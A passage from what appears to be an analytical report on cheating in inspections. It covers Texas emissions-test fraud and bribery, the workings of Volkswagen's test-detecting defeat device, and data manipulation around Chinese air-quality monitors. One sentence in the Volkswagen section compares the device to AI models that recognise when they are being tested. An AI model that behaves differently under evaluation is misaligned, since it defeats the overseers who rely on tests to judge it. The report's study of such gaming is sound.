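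The Texas evaluation also did not compare fraud before and after the state dropped tailpipe tests. Some local estimates of fraud are much higher than any single indicator in the evaluation suggests. An investigator in Travis County told NBC 5 that as many as five million cars a year might have fraudulent inspections, which would be about half the tests done each year in the Dallas and Houston areas.

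Texas also has a more independent source of evidence, roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars. If cars that failed and later passed had been properly repaired, their emissions should have fallen. On average their carbon monoxide did fall, but their hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides rose. False retests or poor repairs could produce this result. Emissions also rose among cars that had passed the first time, so part of the increase may be unrelated to the inspection.

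California's Bureau of Automotive Repair stops cars at random and tests them at the roadside. *12 Members of Smog Inspection Cheating Ring Indicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024) reports that 13.5 per cent failed these tests in 2023, compared with 7 per cent at smog stations. The gap shows that a station's pass is poor evidence of a car's condition on the road, but it doesn't measure fraud directly, because some of the cars that failed at the roadside will have developed faults since their last inspection.

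### Using the records against the cheats

The plug-in test clearly helped by leaving evidence. Oliva could identify suspicious centres but not individual cheats. Texas records link each test to a station and an inspector, and often identify the car that really supplied the data. One station downloaded the same vehicle number in more than 16,000 inspections. One inspector had 1,496 retests with mismatched profiles.

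Palacios and colleagues ranked stations on nine such indicators. Of the 50 most suspicious, 48 had stopped testing before December 2023, the last month in the data, compared with 5 of 50 stations from the middle of the ranking. Some may have closed for other reasons, but the state was shutting down suspected stations at the time. By March 2023 it had suspended or revoked the licences of 412 stations (about 7 per cent of the emissions stations) and 532 inspectors (about 3 per cent), according to Texas DPS's *DPS' Operation Cinderblock Cracks Down on Fraudulent Vehicle Inspections* (2023). The operation had begun with about 270 stations with many questionable tests.

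The state's database had no automatic alerts, so the evidence was useful only when officials analysed the data by hand. At the Dallas shop where reporters saw no cars, a state audit traced 882 clean scans back to early or mid-December 2022, yet the shop was still recording inspections in mid-January. Texas DPS suspended the shop's licence a day after NBC 5 asked about it.

Stations also had a reason to pay the officials who checked them. In August 2023 the Texas Rangers, a state police force, arrested two DPS employees. Texas DPS's *DPS Announces Arrests in Clean Scanning Operation* (2023) reports that staff had sold information to suspected stations to help them avoid detection. NBC 5's *Inspection stations paid $110K+ in bribes to one Texas DPS employee* (2023) describes the investigators' affidavits. One employee allegedly received over $110,000 from three stations, and left a station's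 analyser running for months after recording the station as closed. Someone used the other employee's credentials to unlock two analysers that the system had blocked for suspicious tests. Some shops stopped clean scanning during a covert police operation and resumed almost as soon as it ended.

If the allegations are true, corruption moved from the person who runs the test to the person who can switch the analyser off. That official is far more useful to a station than an inspector who passes one car. The station with the unlocked analysers recorded more than 70,000 inspections in just over five months.

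Penalties for those who run the tests can be light. One Utah repair shop employee who pleaded guilty over fake emissions tests received 18 months of probation and had to pay a little over $700, according to KSL's *Third of 4 auto shop employees accused of giving fake emissions tests*. A few clean scans at Texas prices would cover that payment. Texas has also pursued criminal cases. Police there obtained or served 88 arrest warrants between February 2023 and November 2024, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Announces Multiple Arrests in Clean Scanning Operation* (2024).

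Both states were still taking away licences in 2026. Texas DPS's *Vehicle Inspection Disciplinary Action Report* (2026) lists inspectors whose licences the department revoked in April, but gives only a rule category, not what each inspector did. In California, a proposed decision that the Bureau of Automotive Repair (2026) published in July would revoke the licences of a station and its inspector over ten unlawful smog checks. Federal policy on a related offence has loosened. CBS News reported that in January 2026 the Justice Department stopped pursuing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with emissions-control software. It is unclear whether that affects cases about false inspections.

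Texas has also changed some of its technical rules. Since August 2025, every emissions station has had to connect from a fixed internet address registered with the state, or its analysers lock, according to Texas DPS's *News and Updates* (2024), a page the department keeps current. This should make it harder to run an analyser from an undisclosed building, as investigators say one Dallas station did. Since February 2025, drivers whose cars fail because of a communication error have had to contact the department themselves. The system will have more tests to monitor once emissions testing starts in Bexar County, around San Antonio, which the state has set for 1 November 2026.

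Palacios and colleagues had recommended a more direct remedy, in which the state would interrupt a test if the vehicle number the analyser downloaded differed from the one the inspector had typed in. When they wrote, the analyser let such tests continue. They also advised the state to consider interrupting tests on newer cars that transmit no number. None of the department's notices from January 2025 to March 2026 announces such a block.

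A block would stop an inspector who plugs into an ordinary donor car. It would be less effective against the simulators in the California case, in which prosecutors charged 12 people with conspiracy in 2024 and some of them with making false statements. According to the indictment, the simulators sold for as much as $18,000 and transmitted the customer's own vehicle number, along with the data that a clean car of the same make, model and year would send. At the prices investigators quoted in Texas, between 36 and 180 false passes would cover that top price. The Bureau detected cheating devices in more than 0.5 per cent of inspections over about six months, mostly because users made mistakes. Prosecutors acknowledged that the Bureau had at times been unable to detect the newest versions.

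## Volkswagen: a car that recognised the laboratory test

Volkswagen obtained false passes for about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States without bribing the testers, whereas a Texas driver who wanted a false pass had to find a willing inspector. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but the company's software made the cars run clean during the test. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and asthma attacks, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. This was gaming, because Volkswagen changed the emissions being measured and did not need an overseer to ignore a violation.

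Volkswagen admitted this. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that Volkswagen had put the software into 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide and had paid over €32 billion in fines and compensation by July 2026.

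### A published test on rollers

A carmaker needs official approval, called type approval in Europe, before it can sell a new model. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate for each group of similar cars, based largely on test results that the manufacturer submits. One approval covers every car of the type, so a false pass at this stage is worth far more than one at a garage.

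During the test, the car stands on rollers that let its wheels turn, while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. The procedure also specifies the laboratory temperature and the condition of the car.

There are good reasons to standardise the test conditions. A car's emissions depend on how hard it accelerates, how warm the engine is and what the weather is like, so a tester who could choose the conditions could favour a client with a gentle drive. A standard test removes that discretion, and any other laboratory can repeat it. New York's smog inspectors, who could abort a test and start again, show what testers may do with more freedom.

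But when a standard is published, the manufacturer also knows exactly how the tester will drive the car. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors knew regulators would use "specific, published drive cycles". A car that is clean under those conditions passes, whatever it emits elsewhere. Evaluators face a similar problem with AI models that recognise a test.

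The kind of back-check that exposed invented figures in Gujarat would not have caught Volkswagen. The first laboratory reported what it measured, so a second laboratory repeating the test would have got the same clean result. In the bribe inequality, repeating a check raises the chance of detection only if the inspected party cannot recognise the repeat.

### How the software ruled out a test

Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) used the engine computer's software and technical documents to work out how the cheat operated. In *How They Did It*, they describe a "defeat device" as having two parts. One monitors whether the car could be undergoing a test, and the other changes the car's behaviour when a test has been ruled out.

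Volkswagen's software compared the distance the car had covered with the time elapsed. It stored upper and lower limits on that distance for each of several official driving cycles. As long as the car stayed within the limits for at least one cycle, the software kept the clean settings. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every cycle, it could not be on any of those tests, and the software could switch to the dirtier settings.

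The software had to recognise tests reliably, but it mattered less if it mistook an ordinary trip for one. The car would then run clean for longer than necessary, whereas missing a test could have lost Volkswagen its approval. Contag and colleagues report that other carmakers used cruder signs to detect a test.

| Cars | Sign that no test was under way | What then changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cadillac, 1991–1995 | The air conditioning was on, which the test did not allow | A richer fuel mixture, with more carbon monoxide |
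| Volkswagen diesels | Time and distance matched no known test | Weaker emission controls, with more NOx |
| Fiat 500X diesel | The engine had run for more than 26 minutes 40 seconds | Less frequent clearing of the NOx trap, with more NOx |

General Motors paid an $11 million fine over the Cadillacs. Fiat Chrysler denied in February 2016 that its diesels could detect a test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their work.

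Volkswagen had a commercial reason to turn the controls down. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Its larger engines instead used a urea solution to remove NOx. Using less of it on the road allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot.

Some Volkswagen engineers objected. In May 2006, one warned colleagues that the function was pure "cycle-beating" and could not be used in the American project. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and in effect told those present not to get caught.

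In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long on the road in the clean mode meant for tests, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to clean mode only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel isn't turned during a laboratory test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

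### What the firmware contained

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program to search firmware, the software built into the engine computer, for the comparison with test cycles. They ran it on 963 versions of Volkswagen Group firmware and got a result for 924. The program found a potential defeat device in 406 of these (44 per cent), spanning eight years. At least one test profile was active in 333 of the 406, and every profile was switched off in the other 73.

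The 44 per cent is a share of software versions, not of the group's diesel cars. The versions came from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars, so they are not a random sample. Recognising a test also does not prove that emissions changed. Using automated analysis, the researchers confirmed that test recognition affected the settings for exhaust recirculation in 247 versions, which they regard as a minimum.

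The device grew more elaborate. Documents show no test profiles in 2006, five in 2007 and seven in early 2009. Later firmware had ten. In a version from December 2014, when California was already investigating, one loosely defined profile matched ten known test cycles, including those of the laboratory test that Europe introduced in 2017. The match may be accidental, since loose bounds fit many kinds of driving, but it suggests that replacing one published cycle with another would not have disabled the device.

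Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, appears to have written all the code, while the carmakers set the values that adapted it to each model. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat devices for both Volkswagen and its competitor Fiat, and that the carmakers enabled them. They relied on documents from car-tuning websites that carried Bosch's copyright notice, but could not be certain the documents were genuine.

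The program analysed a typical version in under two minutes, far faster than a laboratory test. But it searched only for comparisons with known driving cycles and would have missed Fiat's timer. Code analysis also requires access to the code, some of which the researchers got through leaks.

### How researchers found the gap

The discovery came from driving the cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to test three diesels, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team published its results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). In later slides, team member Thiruvengadam (2019) put the contract at about $69,000 and said serendipity had played a major role.

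The researchers used portable instruments to measure emissions from three cars on several routes in California, and drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that two of the cars also took the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

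The measurement was independent because neither Volkswagen nor the regulator had chosen the routes or controlled the instruments. But it did not establish why the figures differed, since a faulty part or an engine poorly adapted to hills could also have raised emissions. For over 18 months, Volkswagen employees used this ambiguity, giving regulators test results and technical explanations meant to suggest an innocent fault and offering repairs that left the real cause hidden.

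The California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The researchers had found the gap at little expense, but only the regulators could make Volkswagen explain it, because they could withhold approval for the 2016 models until it did so adequately. In September 2015, more than six years after the first affected models went on sale, Volkswagen admitted that they contained the device.

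One of the American settlements requires Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment. That makes it harder to cheat by recognising a fixed test profile, but the measurement is not independent because the company does the testing.

### Who shaped Europe's tests

The excess emissions in Europe went well beyond one company. ICCT (2014) collected data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, which emitted on average about seven times Europe's newest NOx limit. Nearly all the European data came from participants in a European Commission working group that was already preparing an on-road test, so people involved in writing the new rules had evidence of the problem before the Volkswagen scandal.

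The Commission's own research centre had already published road measurements in 2011 that showed diesel cars emitting well above the limits. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that no authority in the EU had searched for defeat devices before September 2015. The committee attributed the slow progress on road testing partly to a wish to spare carmakers further burdens after the 2008 financial crisis.

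The laboratory test had been lenient in any case. Its driving cycle, part of which dated from 1970, had gentle acceleration and long stretches at constant speed. Carmakers could also apply for approval in any member state, and they paid the firms that tested their cars, so, like the factories in Gujarat, they could switch to a more lenient overseer.

Europe began requiring on-road tests for new models in September 2017. A car now has to meet a NOx limit on public roads, where traffic and weather vary, so its software has no single speed pattern to recognise. The rules still specify ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer can design for those ranges and control emissions less tightly outside them.

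The tolerances are the best evidence of influence over the rule. In October 2015, a few weeks after the scandal broke, representatives of the member states agreed to let new diesels emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road at first, and 120 later. These were 2.1 and 1.5 times the laboratory limit of 80. Regulators justified the later margin of 0.5 by the lower accuracy of portable instruments. The extra 0.6 allowed at first gave carmakers time to redesign their cars. The agreed tolerances were looser than the Commission had first proposed.

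The evidence for capture is mixed by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The existing limit of 80 milligrams is a measure of the public interest, and the tolerances clearly favoured carmakers, who had lobbied for leniency. But governments with large car industries also had jobs to protect, and their own motives are hard to separate from the industry's pressure. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because the new rule was much stricter in practice than the old one, under which cars emitting seven times the limit on the road had been passing.

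Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the tolerances, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the Commission had no power to loosen the limit in this way. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities were not entitled to bring the case. It did not decide whether the Commission had that power.

### Emissions since the change

Roadside sensors like those in Texas check emissions independently of any approval test, and a manufacturer cannot easily predict when a car will drive past one. Measurements in European cities have found much lower NOx from diesels approved under the on-road rules than from older diesels. Part of this difference may fade as the newer cars' catalysts wear, but it is too large and widespread for changes in paperwork alone to explain.

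The American evidence is less specific. In *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States*, Meyer and Bernard (2024) attribute a substantial fall in vehicle emissions to standards that tightened over the same years as enforcement. They report that the country's diesel passenger and light commercial trucks still emitted over 140,000 tons of NOx in 2020.

### The dispute over what counts as a defeat device

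In a case brought by 86,000 motorists, an English High Court judge ruled that Volkswagen had installed unlawful software, as Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests* reports. Another case, with about 1.6 million claimants, went to trial in October 2025 and examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. These carmakers argued that their case was fundamentally different from Volkswagen's because emission controls can legitimately work differently in different conditions.

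On 10 July 2026 the High Court rejected most of the allegations. According to its summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a prohibited device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better when it does. Showing that the controls were less effective outside test conditions was not enough. Both sides had accepted that the cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road. On that reading, a car could pollute far more in use than in the laboratory and still comply.

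The judge did find against one Mercedes strategy for controlling coolant temperature and one Peugeot-Citroën strategy for injecting fuel. The law firm Leigh Day (2026), which represents claimants, says three of the 20 vehicles had prohibited devices. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the Mercedes device did not reduce the effectiveness of the car's emission controls, and the company had removed it in a December 2015 update.

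Much depended on how the judge defined an unlawful device. Leigh Day argues that he departed from decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, and that most of the sample cars would have contained an unlawful device under a broader definition. The High Court accepts in its summary that a broader definition would cover devices from all the lead manufacturers, but says most of the individual allegations would still fail. Most of the cars could contain an unlawful device even if most of the allegations failed, because the claimants alleged several devices in some cars.

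The court also said that claimants would usually need test data as well as a desktop analysis to show that a device made the emissions controls less effective. The judge found none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory. This limits what firmware analysis like that of Contag and colleagues can establish in court on its own.

Both sides are still contesting the result. In July, Mercedes and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings that went against them (Clifford Chance, *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, 2026). On 8 October the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), and their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).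 Mercedes has told the court that it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no losses (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

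## Air pollution monitors in China: automated readings and the firms that run them

China's national network of air pollution monitors tests more directly than vehicle inspection whether automation removes corruption or moves it. At first, city governments measured and reported their own pollution. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government automated the reporting, and in 2016 it handed the stations to private firms. Satellites observed the same air throughout, and no city could influence their readings. City governments are the inspected party here because air quality affects their leaders' chances of promotion.

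### Blue-sky days

From 2000, China's major cities had to publish a daily air pollution index. A day with an index of 100 or less was a "blue-sky day", and the central government graded cities on how many they had. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, studied the 113 cities that had to report. In the grading for 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points. If p is the share of blue-sky days in a year, a city with automatic instruments earned

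20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

with nothing below 30 per cent and full marks above 85 per cent. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point, while a day at 101 earned no more than a day of dense smog. Blue-sky days also counted toward the title of national model city, which from 2003 required them on 80 per cent of days and from 2007 on 85 per cent, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*.

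Chengdu's own environment bureau supplied the city's air pollution figures, and the central government had no good way to check them. TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, drawing on the work of the American consultant Steven Andrews, reported that in 2007 the city had 52 days just under the pollution cut-off and none just over it.

As in Gujarat, true pollution might cluster below the limit, because a city short of its target in December can close factories or ban cars for a week. But Ghanem and Zhang point out that officials cannot control pollution precisely enough to make the readings break off exactly at the limit, so a sudden break there suggests that someone changed the numbers. Using confidential daily data from 2001 to 2010, they found such a break for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) in about half of the cities. They found none for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide,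 which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue.

They also compared pairs of similar cities on days with the same weather and visibility. Suspicious reports were more common when the wind was low and visibility was high. Still air lets pollution build up, which gives officials a reason to cheat, and residents who can see across the city are less likely to doubt a low pollution figure.

These tests can detect cheating only near the cut-off. A bureau that cut every reading by a fifth would have left a smooth distribution and passed. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days each year.

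### What automation revealed

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly pollution readings, which were typically higher than the official ones. Public distrust grew, and the government eventually built a network of about 1,500 stations that sent their readings to the central government in real time.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that the instruments for PM10 stayed the same. Under the old system, the city's bureau collected the readings and passed them on without outside validation, so it could leave out the dirtiest hours or report lower numbers. Under the new system, the central government and the public saw each hour's reading immediately, and software raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. Stricter rules on missing data also required 20 hours of readings for a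 daily PM10 average, up from 12, and 324 days for an annual average, up from 60.

Greenstone and colleagues used the switch to measure how much pollution cities had been hiding. They found the date of automation for 654 stations in 123 cities with data from both before and after. At each station, they used a regression discontinuity design to compare readings just before and just after that date, adjusting for season, weather and existing trends. Emissions from a city's factories and cars do not suddenly rise sharply on the day its reporting system changes, so if the readings jump that day and the instruments are the same, the earlier readings were too low.

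Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation and stayed higher. Greenstone and colleagues give this as 35 per cent of the post-automation average of 99.5 micrograms, so cities had been leaving out about a third of their pollution. The increase was more than half of the old reported level.

A satellite measure of how strongly particles in the air block sunlight showed no jump on the same dates. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis and found a satellite jump only in one subsample with different weather data, where it was too small to matter. Cities could automate before their deadline, and some might have picked a clean season to disguise the change. That would have made the measured jump smaller, so it cannot explain the result.

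Hours missing at random would not have lowered the averages, and gaps in the dirtiest hours at so many stations are hard to attribute to chance. Some of the under-reporting may still have been carelessness, since the old rules accepted a daily average based on half a day's readings. The amount hidden varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with their own estimates, 33 showed statistically significant under-reporting, and 12 of those hid more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was generally worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports positive estimates for more than 70 per cent of cities, which makes it unlikely that a few extreme cases produced the average.

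Residents' online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the monitors were automated, though the government was also publicising pollution more at the time.

Automation removed a large amount of false reporting, judging by an independent measurement. It did not clean the air alone, and city leaders still needed low readings.

### Cleaner air around the stations

The central government measures a city's performance by averaging the readings from its stations, so a city can improve its result by cleaning only the air near them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, looked for this in satellite estimates of fine particles across China. After automation, pollution next to the stations fell by 3.2 per cent relative to areas farther away, though the two had followed similar trends until then.

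The 3.2 per cent reduction applies to places within three kilometres of a station. For whole cities, Yang and colleagues found a reduction too small to distinguish from zero. They found 121 policy documents from 72 cities that openly called for special measures near the monitors, such as dust control, traffic restrictions and limits on coal. Satellites that detect heat were 10.1 per cent less likely to pick up industrial activity close to a station than in unmonitored areas. The air near stations also became more humid, as it would if crews were spraying water there.

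This is gaming, but it is less harmful than inventing figures, because people who live near a station do breathe cleaner air. The difference between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation and in cities whose leaders had better promotion prospects. Some officials who could no longer edit the numbers apparently reduced pollution around the sensors instead.

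*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials in Xi'an who stuffed cotton or gauze into air samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low, then put it back when pollution rose.

American diplomats' monitors provide another independent measurement, and they suggest that under-reporting continued after automation. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared their hourly readings with those from government stations in five cities from January 2015 to June 2017. The two sets diverged more often than chance would explain, and the government's readings were more often the lower ones, especially in hours of heavy pollution. Poor calibration is unlikely to cause errors mainly when the air is bad, but local differences between sites could explain some of the gaps.

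### Six operators chosen by the ministry

City bureaus still operated and maintained the automated stations, so the ministry decided to take the stations away from them. It had already opened other environmental testing to private companies in February 2015. *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (Caixin, 2019) quotes an official as saying that environment departments should not be "both an athlete and a referee". The new testing companies competed on price, and some found it cheaper to falsify data.

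The October 2015 tender for the national stations was designed more carefully. The ministry divided the stations into 12 lots and gave two lots each to six firms, under contracts that ran from 2016 to 2018. A lot typically combined cities from several distant provinces, and if a province was split between two lots, no firm could hold both. Officials believed that firms spread so widely would be less likely to form close ties with local leaders. The ministry also paid all the operating costs, whereas Gujarat's factories had paid their auditors directly.

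But the operators had other products to sell. City and county environment bureaus run additional stations of their own, mostly in industrial zones and less urban areas, and buy equipment and services for those stations. The ministry did not forbid a bureau to buy from the firm that ran the national stations in its city, so a city could legally reward its monitor with a contract. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on third-party monitors, lists the chance to sell other services to the monitored firm among the conditions that make monitors more lenient.

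Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts from 2015 to 2018 between local bureaus and the six firms. In each city, one of the six was the official monitor, and the other five serve as a comparison. After the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to give its own monitor a contract in any given quarter, relative to the other five firms. The base rate in 2015 was 12.5 per cent. A general rise in demand for monitoring services would not explain this difference, because it should have benefited all six firms. The increase came abruptly at the start of 2016, and earlier quarters show no trend toward it.

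Both percentages cover only city-firm pairs that signed at least one contract in the four years. Among all possible pairs, the increase was 1.2 percentage points on a base of 0.9 per cent, a similar proportional increase. In the paper's comparison of 291 cities, 34 had a contract with their own monitoring firm after the reform, and these tended to be larger and more polluted than the rest.

### The promotion test

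A city might hire a firm as its official monitor because the firm already had staff nearby. To separate this motive from the desire for promotion, Fisman and colleagues used the age of each city's party secretary, its most powerful official. Senior officials must retire at 60 and need to be able to serve three years in a new post, so promotion becomes unlikely after 57. Promotions also cluster around the National People's Congress, which began a new five-year term in March 2018. Promotion was therefore still possible for a secretary who was 57 then, but unlikely for one who was 58. A nearby firm would have been equally convenient for both, so convenience would not explain a difference between them.

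The increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, with a sharp drop at 58. The contrast is clearest when the economists exclude Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, where party secretaries retire at 65 and the cut-off matters less. In the remaining cities, the increase was 3.5 points under older secretaries, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21.8 points larger under younger ones. With the four big cities included, the older group also shows a significant increase, of 11 points, so the test depends partly on excluding them, though their later retirement age is a good reason to do so.

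### Readings fell and satellite figures did not

The economists next compared each station's daily readings before and after the city's first contract with the firm monitoring its air. They allowed for weather, for events affecting the whole province and for trends in each city.

| Measure | Change after the contract |
|---|---|
| PM2.5 (finer particles), ground stations | −5.4% |
| PM10, ground stations | −4.1% |
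| Official air quality index, ground stations | −3.2% |
| PM2.5, satellite-based estimate | +0.1%, indistinguishable from zero |

Readings did not fall before the contract, as they should have if cities had been rewarding operators that were already lenient. They also did not rise, as they might have if operators had exaggerated pollution to extort business from the city. The drop after the contract was larger, at about 8 per cent for PM2.5, when the economists compared these cities with others that had signed a contract in the same month with one of the six firms, but not the one running their monitors.

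Rain washes particles out of the air, so readings normally fall on wet days. After a contract, rainfall made almost no difference to reported PM2.5. Spraying water near the stations could explain this, because rain would then have fewer particles to wash out. The stations send their data automatically, so an operator would find it easier to ignore a water cannon outside than to edit the figures.

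Local penalties for air pollution also shifted from plants near the stations to plants farther away. Before a contract, an average plant in the sample had about a 3 per cent chance of such a penalty each quarter. Afterwards, the chance for plants within 15 kilometres of a station fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to plants 30 to 45 kilometres away. More than half of that difference came from officials penalising the distant plants more often than before. The nearby plants were larger and dirtier on average, so leniency toward them protected more of the city's output. Penalties for water, noise and other pollution showed no such shift, so a general change in enforcement is an unlikely explanation.

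Fisman and colleagues estimate that side contracts undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. Among the more polluted half of cities, satellite-based PM2.5 improved by 0.56 micrograms less between late 2015 and late 2018 where the city had hired its monitor. In the less polluted half, cities with side contracts did no worse than the rest. To calculate the percentages, the economists divided the 0.56 by an estimate from a separate study, by Axbard and Deng, that real-time monitoring had lowered PM2.5 by between 0.42 and 0.86 micrograms. That study measured the benefit of the earlier automation, not of the later outsourcing, so the range is a rough comparison rather than a precise share of one reform. It still shows that the lost improvement was large compared with what monitoring had achieved.

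### What else could explain the pattern

Lin Yang, who led the study of cleaner air near the stations, discussed the paper at a conference (*Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, 2026). Yang found the rise in contracts convincing but doubted that the paper proves the contracts led to false readings.

Her main objection is that moving pollution away from a station could look like tampering when its readings are compared with satellite data. If a city moved its dirty workshops from within three kilometres of a station to a site eight kilometres away, the station would correctly report cleaner air, while a satellite estimate averaged over a ten-kilometre radius would show no change. Her earlier findings suggest this is a real possibility. The satellite data are also coarser than the ten-kilometre radius suggests, because the original grid cells are roughly 55 kilometres across and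 the economists interpolated between them.

Fisman and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with raw satellite readings on a one-kilometre grid, averaged within ten and then five kilometres of each station. Their conference slides show no visible drop after the contracts. This makes relocation over longer distances less likely, but polluters could still have moved from two kilometres away to four. The decline in penalties near the stations also fits poorly with a local clean-up, though if a city had moved its polluters, there would be fewer left near the stations to punish.

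Satellites may also miss real changes because their estimates are noisy. The margin of error on the main satellite result allows for a true change of about 3 per cent in either direction. A real improvement could therefore account for part of the 5.4 per cent fall in the readings, but probably not all of it. Yang also asks why the satellites didn't detect more pollution near the stations if officials were sparing the big plants there. The paper has no direct answer, but noise may again be the reason.

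She also suggests innocent reasons for the contracts. A firm that already runs a city's national stations is easy to contact and perhaps cheaper to hire. Fisman and colleagues reply that familiarity should build gradually, whereas contracts jumped as soon as the reform began. This reply is weak, because a firm with technicians in the city could offer a lower price immediately. They also reply that the increase was no larger for firms based far away, which had the most to gain from getting to know the city. To check whether cities were buying equipment to match the national stations, they looked at the one operator's contract they could examine, which listed no equipment made by any of the six firms. The age test is better evidence than any of these, since a low price should appeal to a secretary of any age.

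Yang then questions whether the operators had enough to gain. The local contracts were small, and a firm caught cheating could lose its contract with the ministry. In the bribe inequality, that makes L large compared with the profit on a local contract, so the deal is worthwhile only if the firm is almost certain it won't be caught. The risk may be that low when a firm ignores a city's water cannon, because it can say it saw nothing.

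A case she cites from Linfen, in Shanxi province, shows that such risks were real. In 2018, people there blocked the sampling inlets at stations run by one of the six firms, sprayed water on sensors, pointed electric fans at them and restarted equipment at night, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the environment bureau and the operator, and a former director received two years in prison. The firm lost its qualification, paid fines and went on an industry blacklist. The case proves that an operator's employees took part in tampering, but not that a side contract had paid for their help.

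Yang adds that the outsourcing may still have been an improvement, because a bureau that ran its own stations could tamper with them for free, whereas now it had to award a valuable contract. But she also notes that the reform gave each city a single known firm to win over. Nobody has measured manipulation in the same cities just before and just after the handover, so the effect of the outsourcing itself is uncertain.

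Before automation, 123 cities under-reported PM10 by about 35 per cent on average, and automation ended this. The side contracts are associated with a fall in PM10 readings of about 4 per cent, in 34 cities. The 4 per cent figure excludes tampering that needed no contract, and the Linfen case shows that a determined city could still hide far more. Total under-reporting still seems to have fallen substantially, and part of what remained moved from the officials who recorded the readings to the firms that maintained the monitors.

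The ministry could prevent this by barring operators from selling to the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues suspect that such a ban would discourage firms from bidding for the stations, and they leave the trade-off to later research. A second reading that the operator does not control would offer protection with fewer drawbacks.

### Audits of the smokestack sensors

Major polluters in China must also install and maintain sensors inside their factory chimneys, or hire a contractor to do so, and connect them to the ministry's online platform, according to Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China*. The platform automatically marks readings above the legal limit in red. This arrangement is weaker than the one at the national stations, where the ministry chose and paid the operator, because the inspected party controls the sensor. False readings can be deliberate,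 but Dialogue Earth also lists equipment breakdowns, power cuts and poor maintenance among the causes.

According to Envirotech Online's *How China's 2026 environmental monitoring rules are changing the procurement of instrumentation*, China's 2026 regulation on environmental monitoring forbids both factories and their service providers to swap samples, interfere with sampling conditions or alter equipment settings. These bans are of little use unless someone checks the sensors.

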